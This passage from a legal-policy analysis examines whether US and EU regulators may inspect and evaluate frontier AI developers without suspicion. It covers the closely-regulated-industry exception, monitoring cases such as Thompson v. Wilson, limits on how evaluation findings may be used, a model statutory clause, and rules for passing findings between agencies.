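Most of these factors count against treating frontier AI as closely regulated. American officials have no tradition of inspecting developers without a warrant. The Supreme Court counted 38 similar state laws when it upheld the junkyard inspections in *Burger*. Judge Hartz found only nine states with surprise inspections of boarding or training kennels and thought that too few. Only three states have laws aimed at frontier developers, and those laws rely on reports and, in Illinois, private audits.

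Passing an inspection statute would not by itself make frontier AI a closely regulated industry. When courts decide whether an industry is closely regulated, they don't count the inspection power being challenged, because otherwise creating the power would be enough to justify it. General laws on employment or consumer protection don't count either, since they apply to nearly everyone. A frontier developer needs no federal licence, so it has never accepted inspections in return for one.

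The main argument for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry is the danger it poses. Judge Hartz wrote that a new industry posing a substantial new threat, such as nuclear power, could count as closely regulated without any history of regulation. The Hugging Face attack showed that a developer's internal research can harm an outside company, and California and New York have written laws specifically about grave risks from frontier models. These laws apply to only a handful of companies, unlike the rules for hotels. The Kansas rules also applied to a limited number of businesses, which Judge Hartz counted in favour of treating the industry as closely regulated.

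The definition of the industry also matters, because courts resist broad categories. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, reviewing a rule that required charter fishing boats to carry trackers, refused to treat them as part of the commercial fishing industry. A government lawyer would therefore want a court to consider frontier developers alone, because software companies in general are far too lightly regulated, and their dangers too varied, to justify inspection without suspicion.

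Under present law, the case against applying the exception for closely regulated industries to frontier AI seems stronger. The exception depends on what a business owner can expect, and danger alone gives an owner little reason to expect an inspection. The comparison with nuclear power also makes the regulators' case look stronger than it is, because nuclear plants had operated under federal licences for decades by the time of *Dewey*. Appeals courts disagree about how much weight to give danger. The Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat it as one factor, and the Eighth seems to treat it as a requirement. If Congress introduced licences and detailed safety standards for frontier models, the answer could change within a few years.

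Even then, a regulator would have to meet the three conditions in *Burger*, and necessity would be hard to show. Judge Hartz wanted evidence from practice that warrants don't work. He cited a Sixth Circuit case about precious-metals dealers, in which only one dealer in three years had refused to show its records. With perhaps half a dozen frontier developers to visit, an agency could hardly claim that its warrant applications would overwhelm the courts.

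A company might delete a log or switch on a model's filters before the testers arrive, and a regulator could cite that risk to justify inspecting without suspicion. But a judge can approve a surprise visit, and some violations are hard to conceal. For example, a developer that skipped six months of safety tests can't quickly make them up in a convincing way.

Two apparent ways around the problem are unreliable. A statute could declare that anyone who trains a large model consents to inspection, as Kansas does for kennel licences. But Kansas did not dispute that this condition could be challenged if the inspections violated the Fourth Amendment, so the declaration adds little. Congress could also leave the inspection to private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act would. But in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests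 that private railways carried out under federal rules. A court could treat a compulsory verifier the same way, especially one that must report to the government.

### Continuous access to a model

The older cases involve officials entering premises or demanding documents, and access to a model may involve neither. If a developer lets officials send queries through an interface for three weeks, nobody enters a building and the developer has time to object, much as with a demand for documents. But documents already exist, whereas a test makes the company's machines produce something new. Fine-tuning goes further, because officials alter a copy of the model. A court might reasonably ask for more justification than *Morton Salt* requires, particularly if the testers also see internal systems.

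Officials who work at a terminal in the developer's server room have entered its premises, so the rules from *Camara* onwards apply. A remote login that lets them browse the company's files would probably deserve similar treatment, because they still choose what to open.

A permanent login is closer to monitoring than to an inspection. The main recent case on monitoring is *Thompson v. Wilson*, which concerns a Maine rule requiring commercial lobster boats with federal permits to carry satellite trackers. The tracker records a boat's position every minute while it moves and every six hours while it is moored, according to *Brief in Opposition*, by Maine's lawyers (Frey, Wright and Dafoe, 2026). Frank Thompson and other lobstermen alleged that the tracker could also record sound, but the district court found that their own documents contradicted this.

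In November 2025 the First Circuit upheld the rule. It described the searches as "minimally intrusive" and applied across the industry without discretion, according to *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thompson's appeal, AP reported in *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. The rule therefore stands, but the refusal doesn't mean that the Supreme Court agrees with the ruling.

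AI regulators should be cautious about relying on this victory. Frey and colleagues explain that the lobstermen conceded in the district court that lobstering is closely regulated, and that the First Circuit refused to let Thompson withdraw the concession. Some reports, including Mealey's' *Dismissal Of Lobsterman's Constitutional Challenge To Maine Tracking Rule Upheld* (2025), instead describe the First Circuit as having decided the question itself. A frontier developer would dispute from the start that its own industry is closely regulated. The tracker also collects only times and positions, while a login to a developer's systems could expose its research, security and staff messages.

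Thompson's supporters also object that the lobster rule has no end date. In the *Brief of the Cato Institute and National Federation of Independent Business* (2026), Milito, Smith and colleagues point out that police with a warrant to track a vehicle may do so for at most 45 days under federal rules and 60 under Maine law. They argue that an exception to the warrant requirement can't permit a longer search than any warrant could. This argument goes too far if it means that no official may ever monitor a dangerous industry for long, but it does show why an open-ended login to a model is harder to defend than a test with an end date.

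They also criticise how the First Circuit applied the necessity condition. They say the court asked only whether warrantless searches were necessary in general, and then required no more of the tracker than that it reasonably serve the government's interest. Under that approach, an AI regulator that had justified unannounced tests would need little more to justify permanent access. But neither this ruling nor the Fifth Circuit's decision on charter boats is binding in California, where most leading developers are based.

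It is safer for the regulator to order each evaluation separately, for a named model and a fixed period. The regulator then can't observe problems between tests, but it can require the developer to report incidents promptly. If it needs staff embedded at the developer, it would do better to agree terms with the developer or get a court order than to rely on *Thompson*.

### The European rule

For unannounced inspections under EU competition law, by contrast, the Commission must state what it is investigating and have "sufficiently serious" indications that the company has broken the rules. In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice gave national judges asked to authorise force the same limited check that Article 75a of the AI Act now provides.

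*Les Mousquetaires* (2023) shows how strictly the Court can review the Commission's evidence. The Commission suspected French supermarket groups of exchanging information and inspected them, relying largely on interviews with their suppliers, which it hadn't formally recorded. The Court annulled the inspection decisions because, without proper records, the Commission couldn't show that it had enough evidence when it ordered the inspections.

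It is unclear how much of this reasoning applies to a model evaluation under Article 92. A provider could argue that a demand for its weights, source code and servers is at least as intrusive as a search of its filing cabinets. EU law protects businesses against arbitrary or disproportionate intervention by public authorities, and a provider could say that this protection should not depend on whether officials physically enter its premises.

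The Commission has the better argument on whether it needs suspicion. The legislators required suspicion in Article 75a but not in Article 92. The Commission may also use an evaluation to find out whether a model is dangerous when nobody has broken a rule, which it could not do if it needed suspicion first. The Court has not yet ruled on an evaluation and could decide otherwise.

The duty to be specific is much more likely to carry over. Article 92 itself requires the Commission to state its purpose and reasons, and in *HeidelbergCement* (2016) the Court annulled a competition-law request for information because the reasons were too vague. *Les Mousquetaires* also has a practical lesson for the AI Office, which often begins with informal talks. An official who decides to evaluate a model because a provider's answers in a call were unsatisfactory should have a dated record of the call before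 signing the decision.

### Drafting the power

An American drafter can avoid most of this uncertainty by assuming that frontier AI is not closely regulated, because a power that would be upheld without the exception will also be upheld if the exception applies. The periods in the table are suggestions, since none of the cases sets them.

| Point to settle | What the statute could provide | Cases behind it |
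|---|---|---|
| Selection | Every developer above a published computing threshold, in an order set by a published plan | *Camara*; *Barlow's* |
| Frequency | One evaluation a year, and another within three months of a failed evaluation or a reported critical incident | *Dewey* |
| Scope | A written order naming the model, the components and records that officials may examine, and an end date | *Burger*; *Airbnb* |
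| Objection | Ten business days to ask a judge or an independent adjudicator to narrow the order, with no penalty for the time before the ruling | *Patel*; *Lone Steer* |
| Evidence during the objection | A duty to keep the model and its logs unchanged | *Patel* |
| Surprise | A warrant that a judge issues without notice to the developer | *Barlow's*; *Patel* |
| Imminent danger | Immediate access, limited to what the emergency requires | *Camara* |
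| Refusal | A court order rather than forced entry | *Dewey*; *Colonnade Catering* |

Fines for refusing an inspection should start only if a judge rejects the developer's objection and the developer still doesn't comply. If fines of $1 million a day start when the developer refuses, a company with a reasonable objection may give in rather than risk a month of fines while the judge decides. To discourage objections made purely for delay, the statute could set the judge a short deadline.

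A fixed timetable also lets a developer prepare for the visit. Kansas's kennel rules partly solve this problem. A kennel that passed its last three inspections is inspected again after 15 to 24 months, while one that failed either of its last two is inspected again after 3 to 12 months. Owners know roughly how often to expect an inspector but not the day, and inspectors can't single anyone out for constant visits. Judge Hartz assumed that the Kansas scheme met *Burger*'s third condition and noted that it limited inspectors' discretion at least as much as the junkyard law did. An AI regulator could set similar ranges and pick dates within them at random.

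Published criteria will sometimes miss a company that should be inspected, such as a small developer just below the threshold whose model is unusually good at hacking. The statute should let officials who have evidence about such a company apply for an individual warrant, so that they aren't tempted to stretch the annual plan to cover it.

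## Confining access to one statutory purpose

A legislature can restrict a power to inspect without suspicion to one purpose, but it has to write that limit into the statute. Even without that limit, courts stop officials from using a safety inspection as cover for a criminal investigation, but they usually let officials use evidence of another offence found during a genuine inspection.

### When the statute has no use limit

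In 1998 police in Indianapolis set up roadblocks, stopped drivers they had no reason to suspect and led a drug-sniffing dog around each car. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the roadblocks violated the Fourth Amendment because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. The Court told judges to assess the purpose of the programme as a whole and not to "probe the minds of individual officers". Officers at a lawful roadblock, such as one that checks for drunk drivers, may still arrest someone for an unrelated offence that they properly discover there.

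A few months later, the Court decided *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), in which a public hospital had shared test results with the police. In 1988, staff at the South Carolina hospital noticed an apparent rise in cocaine use among pregnant patients. From April 1989, they tested the urine of patients they suspected of using cocaine and referred those who tested positive for counselling, which didn't seem to help. About four months later, a nurse heard on the news that police in another city were arresting pregnant women for using cocaine. The hospital's lawyer then offered to help the local prosecutor bring similar cases.

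The prosecutor formed a task force of hospital staff, police and local officials, and the hospital adopted a 12-page policy. Staff tested patients who met any of nine criteria and recorded who handled each sample, presumably so that the results could serve as evidence. The policy listed the charges a woman could face at each stage of pregnancy. It made no change to the medical care of mothers or babies apart from addiction treatment. Police and prosecutors helped set the testing procedures, decided who received the results and routinely attended the treatment team's meetings. Ten of the arrested women sued.

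The hospital argued that it was protecting mothers and babies. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It accepted that health may have been the ultimate goal, but found that the immediate objective was "to generate evidence for law enforcement purposes". If a worthy ultimate goal were enough, officials could justify almost any suspicionless search. The tests were therefore unconstitutional unless the women had consented, which a lower court still had to decide.

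The Court also noted that the drug-testing programmes in its earlier cases had safeguards against passing results to third parties. A limit on how results are used can therefore help the regulator as well as the developer, because it is evidence that the power's purpose is safety.

An AI safety agency would risk the same result as the hospital if prosecutors helped write its test protocol, sat in on its meetings and automatically received every failed test. But *Ferguson* gives little protection when evidence is found by chance. The majority distinguished the hospital's policy from cases where doctors come across evidence of a crime, such as a gunshot wound, during ordinary treatment and have a legal duty to report it. Justice Kennedy, who agreed only with the result, thought that a later prosecution shouldn't invalidate tests done for good medical reasons. Justice Scalia argued in dissent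 that handing over lawfully obtained results isn't a search, so the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict it.

A developer also has weaker grounds than a patient to object when its information is shared with prosecutors. Patients expect a hospital to keep their results from outsiders, but companies have fair warning if the statute mentions referrals to prosecutors.

Under *New York v. Burger*, a case about a junkyard, an inspection scheme that meets the Court's three conditions doesn't become unlawful because an inspector finds evidence of other crimes, or because the inspectors are police officers. The dissenters objected that the scheme authorised searches "intended solely to uncover evidence of criminal acts", and noted that the police had taken identification numbers from a walker and a wheelchair, which the inspection law didn't cover. New York's highest court later rejected the exception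 for closely regulated industries under the state constitution, in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a New York AI regulator shouldn't count on *Burger*.

EU competition law has a written limit on how the Commission may use information from its investigations, and the Court of Justice has ruled on how it applies to chance discoveries. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court held that the Commission may not use documents from one investigation as evidence in another, but may open a new inquiry to verify or supplement signs of a second infringement that it happens to find. The Court later let the Commission ask companies for fresh copies of documents it had already seen and use those copies as evidence.

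In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Commission had ordered an inspection of the German railway company over suspected unfair discounts on electricity for trains. Before the visit, it told its inspectors about a separate complaint against a subsidiary that ran freight terminals. They found documents about the subsidiary, and the Commission ordered a second inspection while the first was still under way. The Court annulled the second and third inspection decisions because the inspectors had been alerted beforehand to evidence outside the first inspection's stated purpose.

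By analogy, an AI Office evaluator who is testing a model's hacking skill and finds by chance that it helps with a pathogen could open a new evaluation. If a colleague had told her before she logged in to look for signs of a cartel, the Commission would have trouble defending its use of what she found. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not limit how the Commission may use the information it obtains, so a provider would have to rely on professional secrecy and the rights of the defence, which the Court also invoked in *Dow Benelux*. No court has yet decided whether these protections are enough.

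### Defining the purpose

Officials can describe almost anything as a safety issue. If a statute let regulators use information about a model only for "AI safety purposes", employment lawyers could still claim a right to it because a model that screens out older job applicants harms people. Antitrust lawyers could make the same argument about a model that helps companies fix prices.

The distinction in *Ferguson* between immediate and ultimate goals suggests a remedy. The statute can require each access order to state the immediate question, such as whether a named model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. Officials may then use the material only to answer that question and act on the answer. The adjudicator should reject "protecting the public" as a purpose because it is an ultimate goal. The disadvantage is that an evaluator who finds a different danger needs a second order.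 This adds some paperwork, but she shouldn't lose the discovery if the statute lets the second order rely on it.

A law can also limit the purpose with a closed list of permitted uses. Congress included one in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which will require companies in 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reported that the final rule was still under White House review on 1 October and predicted that it would take effect in early 2027.

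The U.S. Code lets federal officials disclose, keep and use CIRCIA reports "solely for" five kinds of purpose:

- cybersecurity
- identifying cyber threats and security vulnerabilities
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious bodily harm or serious economic harm
- dealing with serious threats to children, including by prosecution
- preventing, investigating or prosecuting offences that arise from the reported incident or appear on a short list

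The word "solely" means that an official can't justify a different purpose just by arguing that it relates to cybersecurity. A list of permitted purposes works less well if its first entry is vague. "A cybersecurity purpose" is reasonably clear because it concerns protecting computers and data, but "an AI safety purpose" would again let officials argue that loosely related purposes qualify. An AI statute should list particular harms instead.

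### Evidence and leads

In the payroll example at the start, the tax prosecutor used the messages only as leads to the company's bank records, so a ban on producing the messages in court would not have helped the company. Three American statutes treat this derivative use differently.

| Statute | Information it protects | Main limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Information about the security of critical infrastructure that companies submit voluntarily | Without the submitter's written consent, officials may not have it "used directly" in civil cases | Leads; criminal investigations |
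| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical data on cyber threats and defences that companies share voluntarily | Federal agencies may not receive, keep or use it outside a closed list of purposes | The separate ban on regulatory use covers only a company's "lawful activities" |
| CIRCIA | Incident reports, both compulsory and voluntary | Governments may not regulate a company with information "obtained solely through reporting" to the agency | The same facts from another source |

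The limit in the 2002 Act (*6 USC 133*, now section 673) is the weakest on this point, because an official who reads a company's submission and then finds other evidence hasn't used the submission directly.

The 2015 Act bars any "use" outside its list. Choosing which bank records to demand is a use in ordinary English, so the better reading is that the bar covers using the information as a lead. A similar bill text in the Cyber Policy Portal says the data may not be "directly used" by governments to regulate companies, but the enacted clause omits "directly". A company's lawyer could argue that the omission shows Congress wanted wider protection, though legislators also drop words for reasons unrelated to a law's scope.

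CIRCIA could support either side of a dispute over derivative use, where a regulator uses a report to find other evidence. For example, a regulator might read an incident report and then demand the server logs that the report mentions. The regulator would say that it obtained the logs through its own demand, not "solely through reporting". The company would answer that the regulator had used the report to choose the logs, and that ordinary regulation isn't one of the five permitted purposes. An AI statute should address derivative use expressly.

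CIRCIA's ban also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with the cybersecurity agency. AI developers will want to send one incident report instead of several. If an AI statute allows this, it should specify which use limit applies to the shared report. Otherwise, developers who file a single report may lose their protection.

The usual objection to barring derivative use is that nobody can prove it, since the developer can't know what led a prosecutor to a piece of evidence. Criminal law deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the prosecutor. Federal prosecutors can compel a witness to testify despite the privilege against self-incrimination, but they can't then use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against him. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court required them to prove that any evidence they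 later use against him came from an independent source. Companies don't have the privilege, so a developer gets comparable protection only if the statute provides it.

Prosecutors can lose convictions under this rule. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran–Contra affair, because witnesses might have drawn on testimony he had given Congress under immunity. Prosecutors had taken care to avoid his testimony, but they couldn't control what their witnesses had seen on television. They dropped the case the following year. The risk would be smaller with a developer's test logs, because the agency can record everyone who opens the file. The section on how purpose limits hold up in practice covers whether officials respect such limits when no trial is expected.

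### Making the second agency obtain the material itself

A legislature can instead let a second agency act on leads but require it to obtain the evidence under its own powers. The company then at least gets the protections of the second agency's procedure, such as a warrant application or a hearing. The position under *Dow Benelux* is roughly the same, and the Court took a similar approach to national authorities in the Spanish Banks case, described in the section on passing findings between authorities in the European Union and the United Kingdom.

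The requirement is much weaker if the second agency can also demand documents without suspicion, as the Federal Trade Commission can under *Morton Salt*. Its staff could read the safety agency's file and, the next day, write a demand naming the documents they want. The requirement has an effect only if the second agency needs grounds for its demand and cannot take them from the protected file.

### Exceptions

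A strict use limit could also protect a company that has done something seriously wrong. The limit can avoid most of this problem by not covering the underlying facts. CIRCIA keeps incident reports out of court, along with records that a company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing them, but it leaves the company's other records open to discovery. A prosecutor who could have obtained an embarrassing email without the report can therefore still obtain it if the company attaches it to the report.

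This argument is less persuasive when only the safety agency would ever have found the offence, because some offenders will then escape. But the government would not have had the evidence without a power to inspect without suspicion. Letting some offenders escape therefore seems acceptable for offences like tax evasion, though it would not be where lives are at risk.

**Danger to life.** CIRCIA allows officials to respond to a "specific" threat of death or serious bodily harm, even if it isn't imminent. An AI statute should do the same. If a model that gives workable help with a pathogen is due for release in three weeks, the danger isn't imminent yet, but health authorities need to start work. CIRCIA also covers a specific threat of "serious economic harm", which is too broad for an AI statute because almost any bad news about a large developer could hurt investors. Damage to critical infrastructure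 would be a better test. This exception should let officials prevent harm and, as CIRCIA mostly does, leave punishment to the exceptions for crime.

If a statute lets information be used to prosecute serious crime, listing specific offences is safer than allowing any offence with a long maximum sentence. The broader rule would cover nearly everything developers worry about, since federal tax evasion carries up to five years in prison and securities fraud up to 25. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows information to be used to prosecute espionage, theft of trade secrets, and offences under particular sections of the U.S. Code on fraud and identity theft. Citing the sections helps because "fraud" alone would cover far more than the identity fraud and computer crime in them. For frontier models, the list might include stealing model weights and helping to make a weapon capable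 of mass casualties.

CIRCIA's ban on using reports as evidence applies to "any trial" and has no express exception for false reports. Read literally, it could keep a report out of the trial of the person who lied in it. An AI statute should include exceptions for false statements and destroying evidence, because a safety regulator that can't punish lies will soon have little reliable information.

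CIRCIA's protection covers a company's answers to the agency's requests for information. If the company fails to answer and the agency has to issue a subpoena, the agency may pass the results to prosecutors or regulators for use against the company. If an AI statute copies this rule, it should keep the use limit for a developer that asks a judge to narrow an access order, because that developer is using its right to precompliance review.

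Some critics worry more about secrecy than about immunity. When Congress considered the 2002 Act, witnesses said that its exemption from public records law would "cast a shroud of secrecy" over an important part of the new Department of Homeland Security's work (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Supporters replied that companies wouldn't volunteer information without a guarantee of confidentiality. This argument is weaker when disclosure is compulsory. But a use limit doesn't require secrecy, and even the 2002 Act lets the government warn the public about threats if it protects the source and any proprietary information (U.S. Code).

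A legislature could also separate investigation from enforcement entirely. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November 2026, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to find the causes of major cyber incidents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board would have no enforcement powers and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. Such a board could work well for an inquiry like the one into the Hugging Face attack, but the approach wouldn't suit the AI Office or any other regulator that has to use its evaluators' findings to enforce safety rules.

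### Remedies

Agencies have less reason to respect a use limit if breaking it carries no penalty. The 2002 Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose protected information without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. But this penalty covers only disclosure, so it would not apply to the tax prosecutor, who disclosed nothing.

The remedy that would matter most to him is exclusion, meaning that the court refuses to hear the evidence he derived from the messages. Annulment had a similar effect in *Deutsche Bahn*, because the Commission lost the inspection decisions on which its new evidence was based. But exclusion only helps companies that end up in court. It doesn't stop an agency from using protected information to decide which developer to investigate next, or to press for a settlement.

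Regular audits can catch some misuse of shared data. The 2015 Act requires inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, to report to Congress at least every two years on whether later uses of the data were appropriate. The reports must also state how many times federal agencies used shared information to prosecute a listed offence. An AI agency could publish the same figure without revealing any developer's secrets.

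The 2015 Act's recent history also shows why a use limit should outlast the law that creates it. The Act lapsed from 30 September to 12 November 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). It lapsed again for several days early in 2026. A stopgap funding law keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Industry groups want an extension through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul has held up a long-term renewal over free speech concerns (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

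The 2015 Act's expiry clause preserves the limits for information that companies shared before a lapse. CIRCIA is more exposed to a lapse because it takes its short list of offences from the 2015 Act by cross-reference. If that Act expires for good, lawyers could dispute whether the list survives, so an AI statute should set out its own list.

### A model clause

The following clause is a starting point for an American drafter and assumes that the rest of the statute lets developers challenge an access order before paying a penalty. The clause governs only how information may be used, so the statute would need separate rules on who may receive it.

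| Model text | Reason |
|---|---|
| **(1)** An access order must state its purpose. The purpose must be to find out whether a named model can cause a harm listed in Schedule 1, or whether its developer has complied with a named duty under this Act. | An adjudicator can compare each demand with a specific question. "AI safety" would be too vague to be valid. |
| **(2)** The Agency may use the information only for that purpose and to enforce this Act on the same matter. It may not use the order to look for anything else. If the information points to another listed harm or breach, the Agency may rely on it to make a new order. | This follows *Dow Benelux* on chance discoveries and *Deutsche Bahn* on inspectors with a second matter in mind. |
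| **(3)** No other authority, and no other division of the Agency, may use the information or evidence derived from it, except under subsection (4). | "Derived from it" covers leads. The reference to other divisions matters where an AI office sits inside a larger regulator, as it will in New York's Department of Financial Services. |
| **(4)** An authority may use the information: (a) to prevent or reduce a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious damage to critical infrastructure; (b) with a judge's approval, to investigate or prosecute an offence listed in Schedule 2; (c) to prosecute a false statement to the Agency or the destruction of evidence; or (d) with the developer's written consent. | Paragraph (a) doesn't require the threat to be imminent. The judge in (b) can check that the offence is really on the list. Consent lets a developer whose weights have been stolen ask the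 police to use the file. |
| **(5)** An authority may use the same facts or records if it obtains them from an independent source. A developer does not protect an existing record by giving the Agency a copy. | Prosecutors keep the evidence they could have found without the Agency, and developers gain nothing by handing over incriminating files. |
| **(6)** An authority that has had access to the information must prove that its evidence came from an independent source or that subsection (4) permits its use. If it fails, the court must exclude the evidence. | The authority knows how it built its case, so it bears the burden of proof. |
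| **(7)** The Agency must log who views the information and why. The inspector general must review the logs and publish a report each year. | The log gives a court something to examine, and the report covers misuse that never reaches court. |
| **(8)** These limits apply for as long as any authority holds the information, even if this Act expires. | A lapse in funding or a repeal doesn't release files that developers supplied under compulsion. |

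Under this clause, the tax prosecutor would lose his case unless he could show that something other than the messages had led him to the bank records. A letter from a former employee that reached him before he saw the file might be enough. He couldn't use subsection (4)(b), because tax offences wouldn't be in Schedule 2.

Drafting Schedule 1 would probably cause the most trouble, because every department has a harm it would like to add, and each addition gives the Agency another reason to make an order. Officials could also be tempted to use new orders under subsection (2) to move from one question to the next until they had searched most of the company. The developer can object to each new order, and if a fourth order is based on the third, the adjudicator should ask what the Agency was looking for when it made the first.

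## Passing findings between agencies in the United States

American law restricts publishing a company's secrets much more than exchanging them within the federal government. Unless a statute contains something like the model clause above, one federal agency can usually send a finding about a developer to another. Before sending it, an agency lawyer should answer seven questions:

1. Does the statute under which the agency collected the information forbid, permit or restrict the transfer?
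2. Is the material confidential business information and, if so, what law authorises the agency to share it?
3. Does it include personal records?
4. Which confidentiality duties will bind the recipient?
5. Could a journalist or competitor obtain it from the recipient under freedom-of-information law?
6. What did the government promise the developer?
7. Might the recipient use it to prosecute someone, and has anyone misled the developer about that?

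### The collecting statute

If the statute under which an agency collects information has a clear rule on sharing it with other agencies, that rule usually governs. Federal tax law, for example, restricts sharing even within the government. But many statutes ban only publication.

In 1985 the Federal Maritime Commission asked the Justice Department whether it could share information from shipping companies that the Shipping Act forbade it to make public. The department's opinion, *Inter-Departmental Disclosure of Information Submitted Under the Shipping Act of 1984*, concluded that the commission could share it with other federal agencies. Congress had modelled the clause on one in antitrust law, whose legislative history gave some support for a wider ban, but the department refused to infer one from that history.

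The Justice Department reasons that executive agencies may presumably share what they know with each other because the President controls them. It accepts a restriction only in legislation that "leaves no doubt as to Congress' intent", a phrase repeated in its *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intra-Governmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999). A clause that merely requires an AI agency to keep test results confidential would therefore probably not stop it from sharing them with a prosecutor in another department. To restrict such sharing, the clause has to mention other agencies expressly.

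These opinions come from lawyers who work for the President. Agency lawyers follow them, though courts don't have to, and a developer can't challenge a transfer it doesn't know about.

### Trade secrets

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information "to any extent not authorized by law". An official who violates it loses her job and can go to prison for up to a year. The Act covers a company's trade secrets, processes and operations, including what officials learn about them by examining the company. A test result that reveals how a model works would probably be covered, even though officials produced it themselves.

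The lawyer therefore needs a law that authorises the transfer, and the 1999 opinion shows that a fairly general law can be enough. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, which supervised the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, wanted to exchange some of their proprietary information with other financial regulators. The Justice Department first considered the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets agencies share what they obtain through a "collection of information". That term mainly covers identical questions or reporting requirements for ten or more persons, but the office supervised only two companies.

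The office's own statute let the director take whatever steps he thought necessary for examinations, and use other agencies' staff and information. The department found that these powers implied an authority to share, because a law only has to authorise disclosure "in a general way".

An AI regulator could have the same problem with the Paperwork Reduction Act, since only a handful of developers may cross its threshold. Office of Management and Budget rules help by treating a reporting duty in a general regulation as one that applies to ten or more persons. But an order to test one named model isn't a general reporting duty, so the regulator's lawyer would have to find authority for it elsewhere.

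The purpose of the transfer also matters. The 1999 opinion assumed that sharing would help the housing office do its own job. In *Emerson Electric v. Schlesinger* (1979), a federal appeals court let two agencies exchange companies' records, but both agencies were responsible for ending employment discrimination. If a safety agency sends test logs to a securities prosecutor, the transfer mainly helps the prosecutor. A careful lawyer at the safety agency would record how the transfer also serves that agency's mission, and would hesitate if she couldn't identify a way it did.

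Courts have not settled whether the Trade Secrets Act applies to exchanges between federal agencies. The court in *Emerson* seriously doubted that it does, but had already found that the exchange was authorised. In *Shell Oil v. Department of Energy* (1979), another court assumed that the Act applied, then allowed the department to share oil companies' data with any federal agency that had a legitimate need. The companies lost in both cases, so the Act probably gives developers little protection against sharing within the government.

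### Personal records

The Privacy Act clearly restricts exchange between agencies, because it forbids disclosure "to another agency" as well as to outsiders. But it protects only citizens and permanent residents, not companies, and covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. If an agency files AI agents' transcripts by test run, the Act probably doesn't apply, even if the transcripts mention users by name. It does apply to an interview filed under an engineer's name.

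The Act also has broad exceptions. An agency may share records for a "routine use" that it has announced in advance and that is compatible with the reason it collected them. It may also share them for law enforcement if the head of the receiving agency asks in writing and specifies which part is needed and for which investigation. The lawyer can often avoid the problem by removing names from the file before she sends it.

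### Confidentiality after the transfer

When one agency shares information with another, 44 U.S.C. 3510(b), part of the Paperwork Reduction Act, applies the sender's disclosure rules and penalties to the recipient's staff, in addition to the recipient's own rules. The provision refers to any information an agency has obtained. But the Act generally doesn't apply to information collected while investigating a particular company, so the sender's lawyer should get the recipient's promise in writing rather than rely on the provision.

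This protection covers unlawful disclosure but not use, so it would not stop the tax prosecutor in the earlier example.

It also doesn't bind state officials. An export trade statute deals with this by letting officials share information with a federal or state agency only if the agency accepts the same limits on disclosure (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 4019. Disclosure of information*). An AI statute could copy this condition and also limit how the agency uses the information.

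### Requests from the public

Once a second agency holds a finding, anyone can request it from that agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The main protection for companies is Exemption 4, which, according to the *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person".

The Supreme Court made information easier to protect in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual shops took in food stamps each year. The Court rejected an earlier test, under which the government usually had to show that releasing information it had required companies to submit would cause substantial competitive harm. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually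 keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary, so both the collecting agency and the agency receiving the information should give one in writing.

Findings are harder to protect than documents. A score that officials calculated from their own tests may not count as information "obtained from" the developer, although the exemption might still cover parts that reveal what the developer supplied. If no exemption applies, FOIA requires release, and the Trade Secrets Act doesn't prevent it because FOIA authorises the disclosure.

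Agencies can generally release information even when a FOIA exemption would let them withhold it. But the Trade Secrets Act separately prohibits disclosure of business information, as the Justice Department's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) explains. An AI statute should expressly exempt the agency's own findings where release would be dangerous, so that officials don't have to fit them into an exemption for documents that companies submit.

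### When a promise of confidentiality becomes property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay compensation if it breaks a statutory promise of confidentiality. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register their products. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on its data, objected when the law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

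The Court accepted that the data were property to the extent that Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted them:

- Before October 1972 the pesticide law contained no promise. The Trade Secrets Act didn't fill the gap, because it gave no assurance against the agency's own use of the data.
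- From then until September 1978 a company could mark data as trade secrets. The law barred the agency from disclosing them or using them for a competitor without the company's consent. Breaking this promise could be a taking if the company did not receive enough compensation.
- After September 1978 the law set out in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto couldn't reasonably expect more protection than that, and it chose to submit data in return for registration.

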